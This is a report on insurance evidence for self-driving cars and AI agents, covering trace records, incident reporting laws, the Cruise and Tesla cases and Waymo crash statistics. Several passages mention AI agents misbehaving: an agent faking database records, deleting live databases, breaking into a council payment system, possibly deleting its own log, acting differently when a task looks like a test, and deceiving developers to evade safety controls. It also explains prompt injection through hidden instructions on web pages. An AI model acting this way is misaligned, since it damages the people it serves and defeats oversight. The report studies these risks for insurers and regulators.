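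The Department for Transport expects privacy problems if it requires manufacturers to share data beyond what a claim needs, especially data on where people went and how they behaved. Most of these problems are avoidable when the data is used for pricing, because an insurer needs monthly totals for each software version, such as miles driven with the system on, emergency manoeuvres and collisions, and doesn't need to know who was in the car.

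Totals do less to address the commercial objection. System developers may regard some of the data as intellectual property, and a company with a high collision rate has reason to keep it from customers and rivals. An insurer could agree to keep the totals secret, but then nobody else could check its measurements. Insurers may also be wise to limit their requests while the rules are unsettled. In a law-firm article from late November, *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, Allchorne (2026) advised them to avoid requests beyond core data sets if possible.

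### Tesla's safety data in Europe

Europe had a public argument about commercial secrecy in 2026, over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay strict attention throughout. The dispute is about evidence for approving the system rather than data for settling claims.

The Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in April and then promoted it across the EU. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reported that RDW would not tell the public how it had evaluated the system or why it had found it safe. RDW said publishing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had been pressing RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential, according to emails Reuters obtained through a public-records request.

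RDW maintains that the decision was its own, and six other European regulators, including Germany's, have also refused to publish test data, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters reporting. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at Leeds, argued that the tests and results should be public because the public has an interest in them.

Tesla's own safety figures show why outsiders would want to check them. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reported researchers' criticism of figures Tesla presented in Sweden and the Netherlands. According to 凤凰网, Tesla compared FSD crashes that set off an airbag with a national figure that also included minor crashes. If one crash in five sets off an airbag, that method would make a system look five times safer than an equally safe fleet. Tesla also compared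 its cars with an American fleet whose average age is over 12 years, without adjusting for the fact that newer cars are safer.

Tesla's European study compared FSD cars driven by its own professional drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the study for Reuters (*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, Claims Journal, 2026) and found that the FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates. If the baseline were 3 crashes per million miles, a system that crashed twice as often would still have about a 55% chance of covering 100,000 miles without a crash. Tesla instead counted events such as horn use and hard braking. The researchers thought hard braking could be a useful sign of danger but horn use was a poor one, and all seven said the study provided no evidence that FSD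 prevents fatal crashes.

RDW said it had not relied on Tesla's statistics and had done its own extensive testing on closed tracks and public roads. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell how good the testing was. Regulators in other countries are now relying heavily on the Dutch work to decide how to vote on EU-wide approval. Some of the test documents may contain trade secrets, but the number of miles tested and how often a driver had to intervene seem unlikely to help a rival copy the software.

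### A minimum record for an AI agent

The basic record of an agent's work is its trace, the sequence of messages, tool calls and actions during a task. A tool call is a request from the model to use another program, such as to search a website or delete a file. No equivalent of Regulation 157 specifies what a business agent's trace must contain. A record sufficient to settle most claims would need at least seven items.

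| Item | What it can settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether a new model changed the agent's behaviour | Model provider, agent developer |
| Instructions | Whether somebody asked for the harmful action | Developer for standing instructions, deployer for the task |
| Permissions | Whether the agent should have had access at all | Deployer |
| Tool calls | What the agent tried to do, and in what order | Developer or deployer; provider sees the model's requests |
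| Approvals | Whether a person agreed, and what the screen told them | Deployer |
| Outside content read | Whether an outsider misled the agent | Developer or deployer; provider for a limited time |
| Resulting changes | What the agent damaged, and what is recoverable | Owner of the affected system |

Trout and colleagues recommend requiring much of this before a loss, including version control and logs of tool calls, inputs and outputs. They would also require records of near misses and pre-deployment tests, so that an insurer could compare what the policyholder promised with what it did. Without such records, a claims adjuster has little more than the policyholder's account. The agent's account may be no more reliable, given that the Replit agent filled a database with fake records.

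Recording an agent is harder than recording a car because there is no single switch to log. A British motor insurer first needs to know whether the self-driving feature was on. An insurer covering an agent may need to know which company's part of the system failed. Trout and colleagues give the example of a policy that excludes errors originating in the underlying model. To apply that exclusion, an adjuster might have to rerun the same prompts on the model without the developer's software, then check the agent's standing instructions and any documents it looked up. If the model made the same mistake, that would point to the provider. But models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single rerun is weak evidence, and the provider may have withdrawn the version the agent used.

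Storage again costs little. If an agent does 50,000 tasks a year and each trace takes up 2 megabytes, six years of traces (the normal time limit for a contract claim in England) come to 600 gigabytes. At 2p per gigabyte a month, that costs £12 a month. Protecting the traces for as long as the company keeps them is harder, because they can contain customers' emails, medical details and passwords.

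The trace also needs protection from both the agent and its deployer. A deployer that expects to lose a claim has a reason to get rid of the evidence, and an agent with broad permissions could delete its own log. Insurers could adapt the rule that a car cannot drive itself unless its recorder is working. The policy would cover a task only if the deployer had stored its trace where the agent could not alter it.

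### What model providers could supply

Model providers already hold some of the information insurers need. Trout and colleagues suggest that providers share it with insurers, as some cloud computing companies do for cyber insurance. For an individual claim, a provider could confirm the model version and the tool calls the model requested, which would be a useful independent check on the deployer's log.

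To help insurers set prices, the provider could report how much a customer uses the model, how often the agent takes high-impact actions such as moving money, and whether the customer has switched off the provider's content filter. It could also report how often its safeguards block the customer's requests. Trout and colleagues would also like anonymous summaries of what the agent is used for, so that an insurer would notice if a customer-support agent had started giving financial advice.

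Like a car's monthly totals, most of these figures need not reveal anybody's messages. But a provider can see only what passes through its model. It knows that the model sent a command to delete a database, and perhaps that the deployer's software reported success, but not whether the deployer had a backup. It may not know whether a person clicked "approve" unless the deployer's software sends it that information.

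Confidentiality limits access to the other records. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no copy of their prompts or the model's answers. The instructions a developer writes may be its main trade secret. Providers are also unlikely to let an insurer examine a model's internals to find out why it made a particular choice. Trout and colleagues expect objections based on trade secrets and security, and doubt that such examinations will be practical soon because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are.

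A company that holds good evidence may still not want to examine it. Trout and colleagues warn that policyholders and insurers sometimes suppress an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as has happened in cyber insurance.

### One missing web page

Suppose the hosting company whose agent deleted the retailer's database has two policies from different insurers. Its professional liability policy covers mistakes by its agents but excludes attacks by outsiders. Its cyber policy covers liability for attacks but not for mistakes. While clearing out test records, the agent looks up a command on a public forum and then deletes the live database. Six weeks later the retailer claims £200,000.

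The hosting company has kept the model version, the instructions, the permissions and every tool call. Its log contains the forum page's address but not its text. The model provider received the text when the model read the page, but deletes such data after 30 days. Somebody has since edited the page.

Two explanations fit the remaining evidence. The page may have contained hidden instructions for any AI agent to delete the databases it could reach, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the page may have been harmless, and the agent confused the live database with a test copy. The tool calls and the damage would be the same in both cases. Sending the agent back to the page won't help, because the text has changed. Even an archived copy might not show which happened, because a website can show AI agents a different version from the one everyone else sees.

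A court would have to decide the case on the burden of proof. In England a policyholder must prove that a loss falls within the cover, and an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. The hosting company can't prove an attack, so the cyber insurer pays nothing. The liability insurer can't prove one either, so it can't rely on its exclusion and has to pay. The retailer gets its money, but the liability insurer has paid a claim that an agent's mistake may not have caused. If it pays ten such claims in a year, agents' mistakes could have caused any number of them, from none to ten.

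A saved copy of the page, perhaps 50 kilobytes, would probably have settled the matter. A car's camera images serve the same purpose because they record what the system had in front of it. Keeping copies is easy for a public forum but more sensitive when the agent has been reading a customer's inbox. The hosting company could keep those copies encrypted and send the insurer only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from the file. If a claim followed, an investigator could open the copy and recalculate the code, which would not match if anyone had altered the file.

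## Reporting and investigating incidents

After the Leeds collision, the software company could receive three requests for the same recording. The motor insurer's claims adjuster wants to know who pays, and can do that job well without learning why the taxi turned. A regulator wants to know whether the other 199 taxis should go out tomorrow. The cyclist's missing lights reduced the damages, but the regulator would also ask whether the taxis can detect an unlit bicycle. A no-blame inspector wants to prevent the next collision, and might recommend changing the software, the junction or the approval tests without deciding who was at fault.

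### Britain's regulator and inspectors

Under the 2024 Act, an in-use regulator will monitor authorised vehicles once they are on the road. It can send an ASDE or an operator an information notice, which requires documents or data by a deadline, or an interview notice, which requires the company to provide someone to answer questions. That person can be anyone who does or did paid work for the company, including a former contractor living abroad. Prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, with exceptions mainly for cases about false or withheld information.

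A company that gives the regulator misleading safety information commits an offence even if nobody asked for the information, unless it can prove it took all reasonable care. Anyone who destroys safety information to keep it from the regulator faces up to five years in prison. The Department for Transport also expects each company to nominate a senior person to be responsible for the accuracy of its reports. That person must consent to the role because a court could punish them personally if the company breaks these rules.

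The regulator will give advice and warnings before it issues compliance notices, imposes fines or withdraws authorisation. It can also issue a redress notice, which may require the company to compensate other road users for damage or annoyance. An underwriter covering an ASDE would struggle to estimate the cost of these sanctions because the department has not settled the maximum fine. Its call for evidence listed options from under £10 million to over £25 million.

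The inspectors will be civil servants who work like Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators. They can investigate near misses as well as collisions, whether or not a vehicle was at fault. The UK Parliament gave them the power to search premises, usually with a warrant, and to interview witnesses before the police do. They cannot punish anyone, and their recommendations are not binding.

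A firewall will stop the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence, so an engineer can admit a mistake to an inspector without giving the regulator grounds for a fine. Inspectors cannot give an opinion on liability in their reports, but they can include findings from which a reader could infer it. Such findings would help the insurer in Leeds, because proving a defect is the expensive part of recovering the £300,000. However, the Act leaves ministers to decide whether the reports are admissible in court. If they are not, the insurer could read in a report that the software failed to respond to the cyclist and still have to pay its own experts to prove it.

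None of this is in operation yet. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* gives 2027 as the target for implementing the whole Act. The inspectors can investigate only incidents involving authorised vehicles, and no vehicles are authorised yet. The permit scheme for driverless passenger services has its own sanctions. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, the transport minister Lightwood (2026) promised independent monitoring of those services once they start.

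### The American reporting order

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Its current rules, set out in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), apply to named manufacturers and operators.

| Crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days after the company learns of it |
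| A vehicle needs towing (self-driving systems only) | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Damage will probably exceed $1,000 (self-driving systems only) | 15th of the following month |
| Damage is smaller, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved (self-driving systems only) | 15th of the following month |

A crash falls under the reporting rule if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot avoid a report because the software handed back control just before the impact. The company also has to report an allegation before checking whether it is true. A news story, insurance claim or lawsuit starts the reporting period. Late or untruthful reports can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

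NHTSA publishes most of each report. A company can ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. An outsider may therefore learn how serious the injuries in a crash were but not which version of the software was driving, which an insurer pricing the newest version would want to know.

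The 2025 amendment relaxed the reporting rules, which had required one report of a serious crash within a day and another within ten days. Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) notes the exemption for minor damage. The exemption mostly covers bumps from other vehicles. These accidents cost little, but a crash count that includes them only before June 2025 will fall even if the self-driving cars drive no better.

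Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* noted earlier public speculation that the new administration would go further and repeal the order. NHTSA's chief counsel wanted manufacturers to "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The order is set to expire in April 2028, but Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* described a plan to make the reporting duty permanent. A 2026 filing by the US Department of Transportation still described the order as amended in 2025.

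NHTSA found that companies had misclassified systems in some reports, listing driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones and vice versa. These errors matter to insurers because they can put a human driver's crash on a driverless car's record.

### Cruise leaves out the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

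Cruise gave NHTSA, the federal regulator, the full video the next day, according to their later consent order. But the written report it filed afterward did not mention the dragging. The ten-day report also omitted it, as the Products Liability Law Reporter noted, and Cruise corrected the omission only in an update the following month.

California's regulators initially received footage that ended when the taxi first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. Cruise said it had shown them everything. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that bad internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings and that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department then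 withdrew Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

California's utilities regulator later fined Cruise $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*, and NHTSA then fined it $1.5 million in September 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. Prosecutors put the charge on hold under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), partly because Cruise had investigated itself promptly and offered to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but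 escapes prosecution*.

The fines total about $2.1 million. The pedestrian separately reached what ArcaMax calls a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more than the fines or the settlement, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The facts came out before the settlement, because regulators had the video and talked to each other.

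### Tesla's missing recording

The outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla* depended on a recording that the plaintiffs had to find themselves. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee should have been watching the road, but he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

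The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a recording of the crash to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. An expert the plaintiffs hired recovered evidence of the recording from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the recording on its servers. Tesla's lawyers admitted that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

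On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It assessed the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

These facts came out in litigation six years after the crash. NHTSA's reporting order did not exist in 2019, and McGee had already settled with the victims, which did not require the car's data. The plaintiffs' claim was large enough to justify the cost of a forensic expert, but an insurer could not justify that cost for a £40,000 claim in Leeds.

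### A failure without a crash

Some dangerous failures hurt nobody. For example, a driverless taxi in an American city might drive past a road closure and through a construction site at night, and by luck not hit anyone or anything.

If an automated taxi drives dangerously but hits nothing and hurts no one, there is no claim for an insurer to pay. NHTSA's order does not require a crash report either, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. If a police officer happens to see the taxi, a regulator may hear about the incident and restrict where the company's cars can drive. An insurer that looked only at claims would keep charging the same price.

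Even in the Cruise and Tesla cases, where people were badly hurt, no insurance claim is known to have revealed the facts, partly because claims usually settle in private. An insurer could therefore discover a serious fault without the public learning of it.

### Who has to report an agent's mistake

The main laws on reporting AI incidents aim at large harms or at particular kinds of system.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
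|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

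The EU rules cover serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the duty in Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU moved in 2026 to postpone until at least December 2027.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report injuries or deaths that result from losing control of a model or from an outsider tampering with it. They must also report harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls, the developer must report it when the deception makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The reports are confidential, but California's emergency services office will publish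 anonymous annual summaries from 2027.

Deleting the database in the earlier example would probably trigger none of these duties. A tool for clearing out test records is not a high-risk system, and a £200,000 loss is thousands of times smaller than SB 53's property threshold. If the database held customers' personal details, data protection law might still require the retailer to notify Britain's data regulator within 72 hours. The report would cover whose data was lost, but not necessarily why the agent deleted it.

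Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modeled on the rules that require listed American companies to disclose serious cyberattacks. They also want insurers to build a shared incident database from public reports and their policyholders' data. For now, most of what the public knows about agents' mistakes comes from victims, journalists and companies that choose to disclose them.

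### Voluntary and late disclosure

A company that chooses whether to disclose an incident can also choose when. Suppose an agent breaks into a city council's payment system while its developer is testing it. The developer notices within a day but waits three months to tell the council.

A company operating driverless taxis in the US would have had five days to report a crash that sent somebody to hospital. The council did not know about its incident for three months, and in that time it could not check for damage, change its passwords or tell its own insurer. Many liability and cyber policies require prompt notice.

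Voluntary disclosures do not establish an incident rate either, because the developer decides which incidents to publish and can include only those it has noticed. A competitor that published nothing would look safer. If an underwriter charged a developer more because of its disclosures, other developers would have a reason to disclose less.

Such accounts can still be useful because they can include failures that would not appear in a claims file. If an agent deleted a live database and the deployer restored it from a backup within minutes, nobody would have a loss worth claiming. Another deployer might have no backup, so its insurer would want to know that the agent makes this mistake.

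### Finding out why an agent failed

Suppose the hosting company had saved everything its agent read, including the forum page. An investigator could then restore the agent to the moment before the deletion, with dummy databases, and rerun that step many times while changing one thing at a time. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Change | Deletions in 200 reruns |
|---|---|
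| None | 12 |
| Harmless text replaces the forum page | 11 |
| The live database has a clear label | 0 |
| Another provider's model does the task | 1 |

The forum page probably didn't cause the deletion. If hidden instructions on the page had caused it, removing the page should have brought the number of deletions close to zero. The label clearly mattered, because chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 12 to 0 less than once in 2,000 such comparisons. The model also mattered, since the other model nearly always handled the bad label correctly.

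The hosting company had configured its databases badly, and the provider's model was too quick to delete. Fixing either problem would probably have prevented the loss. More reruns could make these figures more precise, but they would not show how a court should divide £200,000 between the two companies. The same difficulty can arise after an attack, because a different model might have ignored the hidden instructions.

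Without the saved material, the investigator has to give the agent the original task again and hope it repeats the mistake. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it might delete a database on one attempt and ask a sensible question on the next. Turning down the randomness does not always make the output repeatable, because tiny rounding differences on the provider's computers can still change it. The provider may also have replaced the model, the forum page may have changed, and the original database no longer exists. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test, and a set of dummy databases might look like one.

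Reproducing a rare mistake can take thousands of attempts. If the agent confuses live and test databases once in 10,000 tasks, 200 fresh attempts have only a 2% chance of producing the mistake, so a few fresh attempts without it are very weak evidence that the agent doesn't make it. The investigator would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. At 10p each, that would cost £3,000, which is reasonable for a £200,000 claim but too much for a £500 one. Starting from the saved moment is much cheaper because the unusual circumstances are already in place.

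### Whether liability buries the evidence

The hosting company might regret running these tests, because the result for the clear label would help the retailer prove carelessness. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to restore the database, pay what it must and not investigate. If every company took that advice, agents would keep deleting badly labelled databases.

American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Trout and colleagues want NIST, the US standards agency, to host a similar database of voluntary reports about AI.

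Incident reports would help engineers more than underwriters. If they omit the agent's name, an insurer cannot use them to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. The insurer also cannot estimate claim frequency from them, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Inspectors can learn more by investigating cases fully, but only about the cases they have time for.

Protection could also hurt victims. The retailer might have a good claim but lose because it cannot afford to repeat tests that the hosting company has already done. American law limits this problem in air crash cases. The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause is not admissible in a lawsuit for damages, but the parties can still use the factual evidence. A similar rule for agents would let the retailer demand the trace and the saved forum page while keeping an inspector's analysis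 out of court. The retailer would still need to pay an expert to test that evidence.

Insurers could also share their files after claims close, when there is less reason for secrecy. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists studied closed malpractice claims, and Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths. They suggest that insurers of agents require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would give a similar project material to study. A disputed claim can take years to close, and by then the model that deleted the database will be long out of use, though the lesson about labelling live databases would still be useful.

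## Measuring how often self-driving cars cause claims

Comparing a self-driving fleet with human drivers requires the fleet's mileage, its number of incidents, and a fair figure for human drivers. Waymo and Swiss Re, a large company that insures insurers, made such a comparison in 2024 using the claims people had made against Waymo's cars. Their study is the clearest example of how insurance data can be used to measure safety.

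### The Swiss Re study

Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) gives the number of claims over the 25.3 million miles the company's cars had driven by then with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Claims involving Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Claims expected from human drivers | 78 | 26 |
| Reduction | 88% | 92% |
| Reduction compared with newer cars | 86% | 90% |

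The expected numbers come from Swiss Re's records of over 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of human driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the researchers matched this benchmark to Waymo's areas by postcode. A national average would have mixed drivers in central San Francisco with drivers in small towns.

These are all liability claims, so if a lorry runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, the lorry's insurer normally pays and Waymo's count stays the same. Waymo and Swiss Re therefore use claims as a measure of fault. The measure is rough because an insurer may pay a doubtful claim when fighting it would cost more, and an injured person may pursue a claim harder against a subsidiary of Alphabet than against an individual driver.

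Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so some of the reduction might have come from equipment that anyone can buy. To check, the researchers made a second benchmark from cars of model years 2018 to 2021 with features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. The reductions shrank by only two percentage points. People driving the newer cars would have had about 20 injury claims instead of 26, still ten times Waymo's number.

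Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. An open claim can close without payment, but new claims can also arrive late. In California, Arizona and Texas, an injured person normally has two years to sue. Waymo had driven only about 10 million driverless miles before 2024, according to the mileage figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), so about 60% of the miles in Waymo's study were less than a year old when it came out. Comparing claims from such recent driving with human claims that have had years to come in would overstate Waymo's advantage. But even with two more injury claims, the reduction would still have been 85%.

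Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the paper, and both companies benefit if driverless cars look insurable. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the claims records are private.

### How much two claims can prove

Two is a small number, and luck could have made it smaller than it should have been. Suppose that a fleet like Waymo's would average λ injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Independent claims at a steady rate follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of getting two or fewer is

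P = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the λ at which the chance of two or fewer claims is 2.5%, which is about 7.2. The lower end is the λ at which the chance of two or more is 2.5%, which is about 0.24. These are about 28% and 1% of the expected 26 claims, so the reduction is between 72% and 99% if the benchmark is exactly right. The same method works for the other comparisons.

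| Claims | Observed | Expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, all cars | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |
| Injury, newer cars | 2 | about 20 | 90% | 64–99% |
| Property, all cars | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Property, newer cars | 9 | about 64 | 86% | 73–94% |

None of these intervals comes near zero. That agrees with *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which describes the study's reductions as statistically significant against both benchmarks.

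This evidence could be enough to decide whether to allow driverless taxis, but an underwriter needs a more precise estimate to set a premium. If the true average is 7.2 injury claims and the insurer has charged for two, its premiums will cover little more than a quarter of the cost of injuries.

An earlier comparison by the two companies covered only 3.8 million miles. Human drivers would have had about four injury claims over that distance and Waymo had none, a reduction of 100%. This is much weaker evidence than the later 92% reduction, because a fleet that averaged 3.7 claims over 3.8 million miles would still have none about one time in 40. The true reduction could therefore have been little more than 10%.

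The human benchmark draws on half a million claims, so chance adds little error to it. The larger source of error is how well it matches Waymo's driving, because insurers usually know where a car is kept overnight but have to estimate how far it goes and on which streets. If the correct benchmark were 21 injury claims instead of 26, the low end of the range for Waymo's reduction in injury claims would drop from 72% to 66%.

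### Why deaths take longer

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate *r*, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% gives

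n = 3.0 ÷ r = 275 million miles

A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below human drivers' rate. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12 and a half years. Human drivers have about 1.03 injury claims per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive only 2.9 million miles without an injury claim to show with the same confidence that its claim rate is lower.

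Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a threshold. The relative margin of error on a count of *N* events is roughly 1.96 ÷ √N, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale.

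Waymo has since driven far enough to partly test this. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, the 50 million miles that Waymo drove would produce about 1.1 drivers in fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about a third of the time.

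Counting serious injuries as well as deaths gives an answer sooner than counting deaths alone. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It calculates that it had 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of about 58. Even with so few crashes, the exact 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

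### Three ways to count a crash

Police and regulators count crashes too, and they count different ones. Four invented accidents show how much the totals can differ.

| What happens | Report to NHTSA | Police report | Claim against the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van backs into a stationary robotaxi and scratches its bumper | Yes, until June 2025 | Probably not | No |
| A speeding driver hits the back of a robotaxi, setting off an airbag | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
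| A robotaxi knocks the mirror off a parked car | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the owner wants money |
| A robotaxi turns across a cyclist and breaks her arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One company's police reports per mile cannot be compared with another company's claims per mile. Human drivers also don't report about half of their crashes, and a third of those with injuries, to the police, partly because they want to avoid higher premiums, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Robotaxi companies, by contrast, have to report their crashes to NHTSA.

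IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American motor insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues work there, and their 2026 study is the main outside check on Waymo's figures. (Waymo's safety page quotes the Institute's research chief under the heading of research partners, but the Institute paid for the study.)

The analysis began with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. About a quarter of these were then excluded because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no real crash, as when a car ran over small debris. For each of the remaining 736, three reviewers read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where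 they didn't. In the end, 159 incidents met that standard, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate TechSpot reported, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Recalculating the result from the study's own counts shows that it depends heavily on the judgement about the police.

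| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those the police would certainly or maybe hear about | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those the police would certainly hear about | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it counts all of its minor crashes, while the human record leaves most such crashes out. Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row as a cautious estimate. They also checked their judgement against the crash reports and found that the police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes" and 16% of those they had marked "no".

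The 68% reduction is smaller than Swiss Re's partly because it counts crashes regardless of fault. In 13 of the 64 crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo. A Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, which is 91% less often per mile than human drivers do. Software can prevent many of the crashes it would otherwise cause, but it has less control over whether another driver hits the car from behind.

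The average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. Teoh told Jergler (2026), in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, that Waymo's cars do neither and, as far as the researchers know, do not speed. Beating the average is therefore easier than beating a careful driver. The average is still the right comparison for an insurer, because its human customers include these drivers.

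### Waymo's own analysis

Waymo keeps its own comparison up to date using the reports it sends to NHTSA. It lists the reports it used, so other researchers can repeat much of the work. In its September 2026 post, Waymo estimated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841. That means about 180 crashes instead of roughly 1,020, regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of the 180 were rear-end crashes. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers.

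An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human crash rate in this comparison by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. This correction is reasonable, but it comes from national estimates, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The choice of streets affects the human benchmark more than unreported crashes do. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Adding unreported crashes would raise their figure only to about 1.9. Teoh and colleagues had to use the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's method fits its driving better but is harder for an outsider to check. Under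 both methods, Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 90% fewer on Waymo's figures and 76% fewer on the Institute's.

In its post, Waymo also presented the 841 crashes as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury. This assumes that average human drivers would otherwise have driven every mile the Waymos drove. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody in them, and people driving their own cars would not have driven most of those empty miles. An insurer that charges by the mile can use the 82% figure unadjusted, but a city that wants to know how many injuries robotaxis prevent has to consider how much traffic they add.

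### What compulsory insurance contributed

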